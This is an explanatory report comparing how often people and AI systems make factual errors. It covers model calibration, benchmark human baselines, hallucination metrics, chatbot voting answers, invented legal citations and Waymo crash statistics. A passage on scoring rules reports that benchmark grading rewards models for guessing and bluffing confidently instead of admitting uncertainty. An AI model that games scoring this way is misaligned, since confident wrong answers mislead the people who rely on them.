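Mistakes in a benchmark can also make a model look overconfident, because a scorer using a wrong answer key will mark confident right answers wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026) addresses this by measuring models' accuracy and calibration error on both the original and corrected questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many academic fields.

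It is unclear how much a model's stated confidence reflects its own abilities. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) compared the confidence judgements of 20 leading models on six benchmarks. On questions of factual recall, the models were confident about much the same questions. After the researchers adjusted for some models being more confident overall, differences in confidence between models barely predicted which would do better. A stated confidence of 60% may therefore mainly mean that the question looks hard for models in general. That would still help a user decide when to check an answer, but not which of two models to believe.

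### How confident a model sounds

Most users never see a model's confidence as a percentage and have to judge an answer by its wording. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people answers from three older models and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models' internal probabilities separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The judgements of people who read the models' explanations scored only about 0.6. Longer explanations made people more trusting but no better at spotting errors. People's judgements improved when the researchers matched the wording to the internal probability, so that a doubtful answer began with "I am not sure".

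Sun and colleagues found that a model's overconfidence can also make its users more overconfident. People who saw a model's answer before finalising their own became 6 to 7 points more accurate, but their confidence rose even more, which doubled their overconfidence. Seeing the model's stated confidence as well nearly tripled it. Jurors face a similar problem when a witness has become more confident since the first lineup.

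### Scoring rules that reward guessing

Training can make a model's confidence a worse guide to whether it is right. A 2025 paper by Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang, published by OpenAI, reproduces calibration charts for GPT-4, an older model. The probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers were well calibrated after its first stage of training, in which it learned to predict text, but not after further training with human feedback. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the programs used to grade answers in such training tend to give higher scores to confident ones.

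Kalai and his co-authors blame benchmarks. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess can only help, however unlikely it is to be right. They checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. A developer who wants a high score therefore has a reason to train a model to guess.

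Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold $t$, state it in the question, and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. With a penalty of $L$ points, answering pays only if the probability $p$ of being right exceeds $L/(1+L)$. Setting $L = t/(1-t)$ makes that limit equal to the threshold:

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L} = \frac{t/(1-t)}{1/(1-t)} = t.$$

In ordinary grading, $t = 0$. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50% and 9 points at 90%.

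This removes the reward for guessing, but a model still needs a realistic estimate of $p$. If the model in the mathematics study had bet on settling each of the 87 conjectures under the rule for a 50% threshold, it would have lost 69 points, although its own estimates implied a gain of about 20.

Kalai and his co-authors observe that most human exams also give no points for a blank answer, and that students respond by guessing and bluffing. Some exams do deduct points for wrong answers, including India's entrance exams for medicine and engineering and, in earlier years, the American SAT, but the deductions are usually small. The old SAT took off a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options, so answering gained points on average whenever a student had more than a 20% chance of being right. A blind guess broke even, and a student who could rule out one option did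 better to guess. India's medical entrance exam gives four marks for a right answer and takes off one for a wrong answer, with four options, so even a blind guess gains a quarter of a mark on average. Neither penalty is nearly large enough to encourage students to leave a question blank unless they are fairly sure of the answer.

The paper argues that people learn the value of admitting uncertainty outside school, where a confident mistake is embarrassing, while models are always taking a test. The claim about people is true of weather forecasters, but less so of doctors who never hear what happened to their patients.

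## People and AI models tested on the same factual tasks

Amodei suspects that models "probably hallucinate less than humans." Researchers could test this claim about error rates by giving people and models the same factual tasks and counting false statements in the same way. Few have done so, and their results conflict.

### Questions, literature searches and summaries

*TruthfulQA* (2021) tested people and AI models on 817 questions, many of which invite a popular misconception. People answered 94% of them truthfully, while the best model, a version of GPT-3, managed 58%. The model gave false but informative answers, the kind most likely to deceive, to 42% of the questions, compared with 6% for people. Larger models were less truthful than smaller ones. GPT-3 is long out of date, though, and the test does not measure how often people or models err on ordinary questions.

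PaperQA2, an AI agent that searches scientific papers and cites them in its answers, did better against people in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024). It matched or beat subject experts on three literature tasks. The comparison was unusually fair to people because the experts had full internet access, search tools and unlimited time, while the volunteer in *ConfidenceBench* had one minute per question. PaperQA2's summaries of scientific topics were also significantly more accurate than Wikipedia's articles, although this compares the agent with volunteer editors rather than specialists. When PaperQA2 looked for contradictions with other research, it reported an average of 2.34 per paper across 93 biology papers, but experts confirmed only 70% of them.

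Studies comparing human and model summaries have reached opposite results. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) used four automatic methods that split a summary into individual claims and check each one against outside sources. Human summaries scored higher than model summaries, by 0.04 to 0.13 on average. In 2023, Tam and colleagues found that model summaries were more factually consistent than human ones.

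Part of the conflict comes from what counts as an error. Someone summarising a news report about a flood might add that the same river flooded ten years earlier. A checker who looks only at the report would count this as an error, even though outside sources confirm it. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* argues that people more often add outside facts deliberately, as context, while models more often make them up, so checking against the source alone penalises people more. Checking outside sources is better for a reader who wants to know whether a summary is true.

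Researchers also know little about how often people make factual errors in ordinary writing. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) notes that research has increasingly focused on AI errors and that few studies directly address human ones. It uses published corrections to study the kinds of mistakes people make. Corrections can't show how often people make mistakes, because publishers correct only the mistakes someone notices.

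### How benchmark makers measure people

Many AI benchmarks include a human score. Their makers typically recruit people online, give each person a sample of the questions, discard the answers of anyone who fails an attention check, and average the rest. Each of these steps can change the score, and readers often can't tell what the makers did. *HumanVQA* audited benchmarks that ask questions about images and found that 28 of the 49 reports with a human baseline omit the number of participants.

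*HumanVQA* also measured how much the test conditions matter. In its main online study, 100 participants answered two-choice questions about images. The researchers varied how long the image stayed on screen and whether participants saw the question first.

| Time to view the image | Question first appeared | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | After the image | 66.9% |
| 80 milliseconds | Before the image | 68.7% |
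| Unlimited | After the image | 75.8% |
| Unlimited | Before the image | 81.0% |

Of 20 models tested on the same questions, 13 beat people in the first condition but only six did in the last, so whether the other seven beat people depends on the condition. An 80-millisecond glimpse is a poor standard for a model that can process the whole image, and *HumanVQA* recommends the last condition. Even in that condition, its participants scored only 60.6% on V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images, where guessing would score 50% and the published human accuracy is 98.95%. A model that scored 80% would therefore be well above people in *HumanVQA* but well below the published baseline. The participants could not zoom in, and they saw only a sample of the questions in a different format, so the published score may be right for people with better viewing conditions.

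Human scores depend as much on who is tested as on the test conditions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, experts with doctorates score 65% and skilled non-experts with web access score 34%, according to Artificial Analysis. Recruitment also affects how hard people try, and a chart could use the label "human" for groups recruited in different ways. *MANBench* (2025), a test for models that handle text and images, recruited participants mainly through a link shared on social media and through personal contacts, and paid each of them two dollars for about 20 minutes. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) recruited 420 fact-checkers from a pre-qualified pool, who earned £15 an hour and spent about three minutes on each question.

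Some samples are too small for the conclusions readers might draw from them. In *RAIL* (2026), a test of how well models understand audio, 24 people answered 100 questions each, and each question got between two and five responses. The questions cover 32 abilities, which leaves about 75 human answers per ability. Even if those answers were independent, a true score of 64% could easily be measured as anything from 53% to 75%. Participants could play each clip only once, so the test measured their memory as well as their hearing.

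The "human" score on a benchmark is sometimes higher than the average person's. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) tested 517 people on puzzles in small interactive worlds, with 20 attempts at each puzzle. Scores varied widely, often because some participants made little effort, so the researchers defined "human" performance as the 80th percentile of the 20 scores on each puzzle. They wanted this to represent an average person who was paying attention, but the method can produce a much higher score than that person would get. Suppose each puzzle is marked right or wrong, and each of the 20 people has an even chance of solving it. About 99% of the time, at least five will solve it, which is enough for the 80th percentile to be a right answer. A group whose members average 50% would then have a "human" score of about 99%. The actual inflation depends on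 how the puzzles are scored. *STREAM (ChemBio)* would require evaluators to justify using a different summary measure for people than for the model, unless they use the human average.

Developers' own reports are also incomplete. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three leading developers' reports from spring 2025 against that standard. The developers gave many of the recommended details inconsistently, and a few appeared in none of the reports.

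A newer difficulty is that the people in a human baseline may be using AI. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests whether an AI agent can build other agents for business tasks. Two people attempted each task, with a soft limit of four hours, and could use Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. On most tasks, the better of the two outperformed the agent. This comparison would help a company decide whether it still needs a person to supervise the work, but it does not show what people can do without AI. The fact-checkers in the complementarity study could also use AI tools, provided they did not rely on them entirely, so any chatbot mistake they repeated would count as a human error.

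### One model, two verdicts

A model can look better or worse than a person even when the questions and both sets of answers stay the same. One example is the benchmark *AA-Omniscience*, which originally had 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and the October 2026 version has 3,000.

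In early November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model, with right answers to 68% of all questions. Its net score, the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, was 46. It therefore got 68 − 46 = 22% of all questions wrong, and declined or only partly answered the other 10%. Its hallucination rate, which leaves out the questions it got right, was

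$$\frac{22}{22+10} \approx 69\%.$$

The figures "22% wrong" and "a 69% hallucination rate" describe the same answers. A reader who took 69% to be the share of answers that are false would overestimate the model's error rate about threefold.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. It must have got fewer than 4% of all questions wrong, but the rate alone does not reveal how many it got right. More is known about Gemini 4 Carbon, which had the highest net score (54) and a hallucination rate of 11%. If it got $a$ percent of the questions right, then

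$$a - 0.11\,(100-a) = 54,$$

which makes $a$ about 59.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | about 59% |
| Wrong | 22% | about 5% |
| Declined or partly answered | 10% | about 37% |
| Hallucination rate | 69% | 11% |
| Right, as a share of right and wrong answers | 76% | about 93% |

Claude gives more correct answers, but Gemini's answers are much safer to rely on. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses $L$ points, Claude is ahead only when $L$ is below about 0.54. With a three-point penalty, Claude would score 2 and Gemini about 45. For most professional questions, I would expect a wrong answer to do more than half as much harm as a right one does good, which favours Gemini.

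The choice of measure can also determine whether a person or a model looks more reliable. A person who answered 20% of the questions correctly and 30% incorrectly, and left the rest blank, would have a hallucination rate of 30/80, or about 38%, well below Claude's 69%. But Claude would look more reliable by the share of all questions answered incorrectly, which is 22% for Claude and 30% for the person.

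The hallucination rate can rise sharply while the number of wrong answers barely changes. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Claude Fable 5.1 with its predecessor, Fable 5, on the older set of questions. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, and the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Wrong answers rose only from about 22% to about 24% of all questions. This increase offset the gain in right answers, so the net score stayed level.

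### Chatbots and voting information

Some AI error rates are reported without a human rate for comparison. In autumn 2026, the political consultancy Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, using voters' questions. McQue (2026) covered the results for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of October's answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9% of answers, the error could mislead a voter, for example by causing them to miss a deadline or go to vote on the wrong day.

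Bot Mutiny reports errors or out-of-date information in about a third of Claude's answers, a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If all seven chatbots answered the same number of questions, the other four had such problems in about 7% of their answers on average. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

These figures are worrying whatever people's error rate is, because a voter who misses a deadline may lose the chance to vote. But they don't show whether voters would get more accurate answers from a person. The obvious alternative is an election office's helpline, whose staff may be temporary. *AI Voter Help Hub* (Chatfield, 2026) describes a call centre in Marion County, Indiana, that uses seasonal workers, and proposes giving them AI support so that they can answer callers quickly and accurately.

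To get a comparable human figure, testers would need to phone helplines with the same questions in the same weeks and mark the replies against the same answer key. They would have to record "I'll put you through to someone who knows" as an abstention, and note whether the worker used AI. They would also need about a thousand answers each from people and models to reliably tell a 10% error rate from a 14% one. Many suitable questions already exist. In another 2026 test, the research organisation ISD put 400 prompts, tailored to ten states, to each of six models.

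Even then, the result would depend on the chatbot. A helpline that was wrong 10% of the time would be more accurate than Claude and Copilot, as accurate as ChatGPT and probably less accurate than the rest.

### Invented legal citations

Court filings with invented citations are the best-documented kind of AI error, but the record only counts cases and doesn't give an error rate. The French lawyer Damien Charlotin maintains a database of court decisions about filings containing AI-invented material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 decisions in late December 2025, some 90% of them written that year. By 10 October 2026 the total had reached 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal technology company.

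The total tripled in less than ten months, but that does not mean that AI tools became three times as unreliable. More lawyers may have used them, and judges and opponents may have become better at spotting the results. The database is also incomplete because it depends partly on contributions from the public, according to *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Calculating an error rate would require the number of filings prepared with AI and the number of invented citations that nobody caught. The exoneration registries have the same two gaps.

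The database also provides no human comparison. Charlotin includes only AI-generated material, so fake citations written by people would not appear in it, however common they were.

UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that AI legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33% even though they retrieve real documents before answering. Researchers could measure a human rate for comparison by giving the same questions to lawyers using a conventional database.

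Researchers could draw a random sample of court briefs filed before chatbots became available and check every citation. The result would depend heavily on which errors they counted. Riana Pfefferkorn, who has studied the lawyers in these cases, notes that Charlotin's categories include false quotations, misrepresented cases and overturned decisions as well as fabricated cases. Lawyers working without AI presumably seldom invent a case, but they can easily misquote one or miss that a higher court has overturned it. Counting only invented cases would therefore understate human error.

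Researchers would also have to compare work at the same stage. A filed brief has usually gone through some checking, while a chatbot's answer is closer to a first draft. A raw chatbot answer is therefore best compared with a junior lawyer's unchecked draft, and an AI-assisted brief with a brief written without AI. Checking can also make AI citations much more accurate. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) audited 69,557 academic citations written by models and found that accuracy rose from 16.5% to 95.6% when three or more models agreed on a citation. When an invented case reaches a judge, the model has made it up and a lawyer has failed to look it up, so the count in Charlotin's database measures human carelessness as well as AI error.

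## Crash records of driverless cars and human drivers

Researchers can calculate an error rate from the crash records of driverless cars, but not from Charlotin's database of invented citations. US federal rules require the operators of these cars to report crashes, and one operator also publishes how far its cars drive. Police have recorded human drivers' crashes for decades.

That operator is Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. By the end of June 2026, the taxis had driven 271.3 million miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The percentage depends on several decisions about how to count human crashes.

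### How to build the comparison

A crash rate can count either crashes or crashed vehicles per mile driven. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Waymo counts its own cars and miles, so the human rate has to count vehicles too. In the United States in 2022, that rate was 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, compared with 1.9 crashes. Comparing Waymo's rate with the lower figure would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

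The comparison also depends on what counts as a crash. Police usually hear only about crashes that hurt someone or did roughly $1,000 or more of damage, and drivers don't report all of those. Operators of driverless cars had to report almost any contact until June 2025, when the government raised the threshold. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Waymo therefore focuses on crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag, whoever was at fault.

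The comparison should also cover similar roads. Waymo excludes freeways from both the robotaxi and human data, and takes human crashes from the counties where its cars operate. It also weights the human rate by location. For example, human drivers in a city might have six crashes per million miles in the centre and two in the suburbs. If they do a quarter of their driving in the centre, their average rate is three. A robotaxi that does three-quarters of its driving in the centre should instead be compared with a human rate of five. If the robotaxi's own rate is 2.5, it is 17% below the unweighted human rate and 50% below the weighted one.

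Finally, Waymo raises the human crash rate to account for injury crashes that people never report to police. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the human rate by 0.68.

### Waymo's figures

With these adjustments, Waymo gives the following rates per million miles through June 2026.

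| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag went off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The number of crashes behind each row varies greatly. Waymo's cars were in about 182 injury crashes, compared with about 1,023 expected at the human rate. They were in three crashes involving serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected. With so few serious crashes, the true reduction in them could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%.

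The correction for unreported crashes applies only to the middle row, and removing it is simple:

$$3.77 \times 0.68 \approx 2.56 \qquad\qquad 1 - \frac{0.67}{2.56} \approx 74\%$$

This adjustment accounts for eight of the 82 percentage points. Removing it would be too harsh on Waymo, because Waymo's own count includes every alleged injury. But the 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo accepts that reporting may vary from place to place. The airbag figures are better evidence because they show an 82% reduction without any such correction.

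Waymo's rate of injury crashes differs little between cities, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. The human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's advantage looks largest in San Francisco, where its rate is 90% lower than the human rate, mainly because the human rate there is so high.

The gap between Waymo's cars and human drivers also depends on the type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with an expected 169. Those 88 made up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes.

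### The insurance institute's count

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared the crash records of driverless cars and human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American motor insurers. Waymo adds estimated unreported crashes to the human total, whereas the IIHS researchers removed minor crashes from the driverless total. To identify these, they read the companies' written accounts of crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had not had expensive sensors or a famous name.

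After the researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant incidents, 736 crashes remained. They judged that people would have reported 80 of these and might have reported another 79, and they counted both groups. Waymo cars with nobody driving had 64 of the counted crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same urban areas was 4.06, so the Waymo rate was 68% lower. For injury crashes, the Waymo rate was 0.28 and the human rate was 1.49, which makes the Waymo rate 81% lower.

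Only 14 of the Waymo crashes definitely injured someone, and the severity of another seven was unknown. Even if all seven caused injuries and none of the human drivers' crashes of unknown severity did, the reduction would be about 72%.

Deciding which crashes people would have reported is subjective, so the researchers checked their decisions against signs of police involvement in the records. They found such signs in 68% of the crashes they had counted as reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 16% of the rest. They conclude that they had probably counted too many driverless crashes. Their percentages suggest otherwise, because they imply that police were involved in about 180 of the 736 crashes, while the researchers counted 159. If the same percentages hold for Waymo's driverless crashes, police were involved in about 83 of them, and the reduction would be 59% instead of 68%. The 59%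 figure may be too low, since a robotaxi could attract police to a minor crash they would otherwise ignore.

Waymo's cars had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles, and 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin they had 3% more, but that figure comes from only two crashes.

Waymo's own result for San Francisco differs largely because Waymo uses a higher human rate, 6.71 injury crashes per million miles compared with 1.27 in Teoh and colleagues' analysis. Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's figure would be about 4.56, still 3.6 times as high. Most of the remaining difference is probably geographical. Waymo weights its figure towards the busy streets where its cars drive, while the IIHS researchers used the whole urban area, including Oakland, where Waymo did not operate at the time. Their human rate is therefore probably too low for a fair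 comparison in San Francisco. Even against that rate, Waymo's cars had 76% fewer injury crashes there.

Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. They were rear-ended 40% less often, but with only 13 such crashes, the true difference could be zero. They collided with cyclists at 1.19 times the human rate, but this figure is uncertain because it is based on only three crashes. Waymo's own larger dataset shows 86% fewer crashes that injured cyclists.

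### Objections to the evidence

Not everyone accepts that Waymo has shown its cars to be safer than human drivers. In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026), the engineering professor Henry Liu objects that the company controls what it shares and that he has not seen "any unbiased, transparent analysis". The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that anyone can download Waymo's crash data and check the calculations.

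The IIHS study appeared six months after Liu's criticism and partly answers it. But it uses Waymo's mileage and the companies' descriptions of crashes, and two of its authors had written a checklist for such studies with Waymo researchers. An error in the mileage would affect both studies, but it would account for the whole 68% reduction only if Waymo had overstated its mileage more than threefold.

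Liu also objects that Waymo's cars have mostly driven on streets with speed limits of 35 mph or less. Both studies exclude freeways from the human figures, but Waymo's cars and human drivers may still have used different kinds of streets. In the IIHS data, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. Nobody has the mileage needed to calculate separate rates for those roads. The results also do not apply to freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the study areas took place.

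A robotaxi driving to its next passenger has nobody inside to hurt, while a human-driven car always has at least one occupant. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS comparison, 31 were empty. 81% of the crashes involving an empty car caused only property damage, compared with 55% for occupied cars. Some of the reduction in injuries therefore comes from having fewer people on board. This can't explain the airbag results, because Waymo's airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car.

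Waymo also has remote staff who help its cars in unusual situations. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, argues that a company can't establish that its cars are safe without describing this "human babysitting". Waymo says that staff give the cars information, and that an outside auditor found its programme in line with industry practice. Crash rates measure the cars and the staff together, so they are appropriate for judging the taxi service. But they don't show how safely the software would drive without help, or whether the service would stay as safe if each employee had to help more cars.

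Software updates raise a similar problem, because the 271.3 million miles cover many versions of the software. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, would "reset the odometer" after each major update. Waymo replies that dividing the miles by version would leave too few for reliable statistics. Both points are right. Pooling the miles gives a precise average of past performance, but a faulty update could make the cars more dangerous long before that average changed noticeably.

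None of this evidence covers other companies. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* reports that operators must disclose crashes but not mileage. The IIHS researchers counted 50 reportable crashes for Cruise, which has since closed, and ten for Zoox, but could not calculate a rate for either. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, accepts that Waymo's cars are safer "on a limited scale", but warns that current data collection could not track a large expansion.

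### How many miles it takes to compare deaths

Deaths are too rare for the same kind of comparison. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, concluded that driverless cars would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety.

The lower end of that range comes from a calculation called the rule of three. If deaths happen independently at an average rate of $r$ per mile, the probability of none in $n$ miles is $e^{-rn}$. To show with 95% confidence that a car is at least as safe as people, it must drive so far without a death that a driver with the human death rate would have less than a 5% chance of doing the same:

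$$e^{-rn} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, a driverless car has to travel $n$ = 250 million miles to show that it matches human drivers. This distance grows as human drivers get safer. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) gives American rates of 1.19 in 2024 and 1.10 in 2025, and the 2025 rate raises $n$ to about 273 million miles. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026. The National Safety Council keeps a separate series, and its *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives a rate of 1.12 for that half-year.

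Proving a small reduction in deaths can take much longer than proving that driverless cars prevent most deaths. If driverless cars caused 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, they would need to drive about 5 billion miles before the difference could be clearly distinguished from chance.

Waymo had driven almost exactly 273 million miles by June 2026, and two people had died in crashes involving its cars. In January 2025, a speeding Tesla hit a line of cars that included an empty Waymo at a red light in San Francisco, killing someone in another car. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo, and another vehicle then struck and killed the rider, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025). A third death came after the period that Waymo's figures cover. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing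 him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a car in Dallas hit a man, who then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane.

The first two deaths led to a dispute over how to calculate Waymo's fatality rate. When Waymo had driven 127 million miles, the Berkeley researcher Matthew Raifman divided that distance by two and got 63.5 million miles per death, worse than the human average of about 80 million. The Argument objects that this compares Waymo's involvement in fatal crashes with a human average based on deaths. Most fatal crashes involve several vehicles, so vehicles are involved in fatal crashes more often than people die in them. Koopman avoids the problem by dividing each death equally among the vehicles in the crash. Waymo's share is then one-seventh of the San Francisco death and one-third of the Tempe death, or about 0.47 deaths in total.

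| Method | Waymo, million miles | Human drivers, million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's fatal crashes compared with human deaths | 64 | 80 |
| Vehicles in fatal crashes on both sides | 64 | 56 |
| Each death divided among the vehicles | about 270 | 80 |

The first method is wrong because its two columns measure different things. The other two methods are consistent, but one gives Waymo a slight advantage and the other a very large one. Two crashes are too few to show which is more accurate.

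The IIHS data allow a closer comparison because they cover ordinary roads in Waymo's own areas. Human-driven vehicles there were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. The researchers found no fatal crashes for Waymo in 50 million miles, but an average human driver would have had a one-in-three chance of the same result. At the human rate, 271.3 million miles would bring about six fatal crashes. If Waymo had only the two described above, a driver exactly as safe as the average human would have a 6% chance of having two or fewer over that distance. If Waymo had three, the chance of matching its record would be 15%. The record therefore suggests that Waymo's cars are in fewer fatal crashes, but does not yet prove it. Zipper reports Koopman's estimate that a clear answer will take about 2 billion miles.

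The Argument considers the injury and airbag figures strong enough to predict fewer deaths. That is reasonable as long as Waymo's crashes are not unusually likely to be fatal. Liu suspects they could be, because taxi passengers may be less likely to wear seat belts. In the IIHS data, five of the 33 occupied Waymo cars had at least one person without a belt. But Waymo reports 95% fewer serious-injury crashes, and if its crashes were unusually deadly, that reduction would probably be smaller than the one for all injuries.

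### Taxi drivers as the reference human

Waymo's figures for human drivers cover everyone who drives a car in the area, but many robotaxis would replace professional drivers. In July 2026, researchers at Hunter College in New York and the campaign group Open Plans argued that professionals are the right comparison. Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* described the city's taxi, Uber and Lyft drivers as 14 times safer than its average driver. It put Waymo's rate of crashes causing death or serious injury at 1.5 times that of these professional drivers.

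*Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026) reports that this result came from three Waymo crashes nationwide and 16 crashes in New York. Even if the data had been sound, three crashes would have been consistent with a Waymo rate anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4 times the professional drivers' rate. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) points out that one of the three was the San Francisco crash in which a Tesla hit a line of stopped cars.

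Waymo identified other flaws, and the researchers retracted the safety analysis, citing discrepancies in the city's data and definitions. *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report* (Nessen, 2026) reports a revised result in which Waymo's cars had 62% fewer injury crashes than New York's for-hire vehicles and 87% fewer crashes causing death or serious injury. This still compares Waymo's driving in other cities with taxi driving in New York, so it can't establish how robotaxis would do in New York.

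Professional drivers are still a reasonable reference despite the researchers' original mistake. If a robotaxi replaces an Uber, its record should be compared with the Uber driver's. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* now calls Waymo's record encouraging but still recommends that companies make this comparison before they get a licence. Waymo says that no public data on taxi drivers' crashes and mileage cover all the outcomes it reports for drivers in general.

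A comparison of taxi services also has to account for miles driven without passengers. Open Plans estimates that Waymo's cars drive 1.71 miles for every mile they carry a passenger, compared with 1.49 for New York's ride-hailing vehicles. Per passenger mile, the 62% reduction in injury crashes therefore becomes about 56%. Robotaxis could also increase traffic by attracting people who would otherwise take a train or stay at home. At Waymo's reported injury rate, they would cause a net increase in injury crashes only if they drove more than five times the miles they replaced.

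### Average, attentive and careful drivers

Teoh and colleagues warn that having a lower crash rate than human drivers does not by itself make a driverless car "safe", because the human rate includes crashes by impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers. A sober, attentive driver is a harder standard to meet than the average driver.

In some of its research, Waymo compares how well its system and a model of a human driver, called NIEON, avoid collisions in particular situations. The modeled driver is "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict", meaning sober and already looking at the danger when it appears. Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for NIEON, because nobody knows how many miles real drivers cover in that state.

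Two other studies go somewhat beyond a comparison with the average driver. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared injury claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models, so newer vehicles explain little of its advantage. In the other study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. The 82% figure is more informative, because avoiding a crash that someone else causes takes more than sober, lawful driving.

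To match Waymo's overall record, an attentive driver would need to have less than a fifth as many injury crashes as the average driver, or about a quarter as many without the correction for unreported crashes. Some drivers may well be that safe, but public records don't show which ones.

Koopman prefers the standard of a careful and competent driver, which British and United Nations rules also use. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026) explains the difference through a crash near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. Parents had double-parked to drop off their children, and a crossing guard was on duty. A child ran out from behind a parked SUV, and a Waymo braked but hit the child, who walked away with minor injuries. Waymo and its supporters argued that a human driver would have hit the child at a higher speed.

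That argument compares reactions after the child appeared. Koopman's standard also covers what the driver did beforehand. A careful driver would have seen the double-parked cars, realized a child might run out, and slowed down early. So the car could have reacted faster than an attentive person and still have been driving too fast for the street.

Changing Lanes accepts much of this but doubts that anyone has yet defined "careful" well enough for a machine. Two professional drivers may approach the same street at different speeds without either being at fault. Courts judge their conduct only after something goes wrong, but engineers need instructions in advance. If regulators treated every crash as proof that the car should have been more cautious, no system could pass. The objection is weaker for a school at drop-off time, where the danger is obvious, and Changing Lanes proposes fixed rules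 for places like that. Regulators could test a car against those rules before it hit anyone. Average crash rates would not show whether a car follows them, because a fleet can have few crashes overall and still drive too fast past schools.

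## Error audits and clinical trials in medicine

Nobody keeps a record of wrong diagnoses comparable to police records of car crashes. A missed cancer looks like a healthy result until someone finds it, and then another physician has to judge whether the first could have found it sooner. Estimates of how often physicians err therefore depend heavily on who checks their work and how. A trial avoids part of this problem by randomly assigning patients to care with or without AI and judging both groups the same way.

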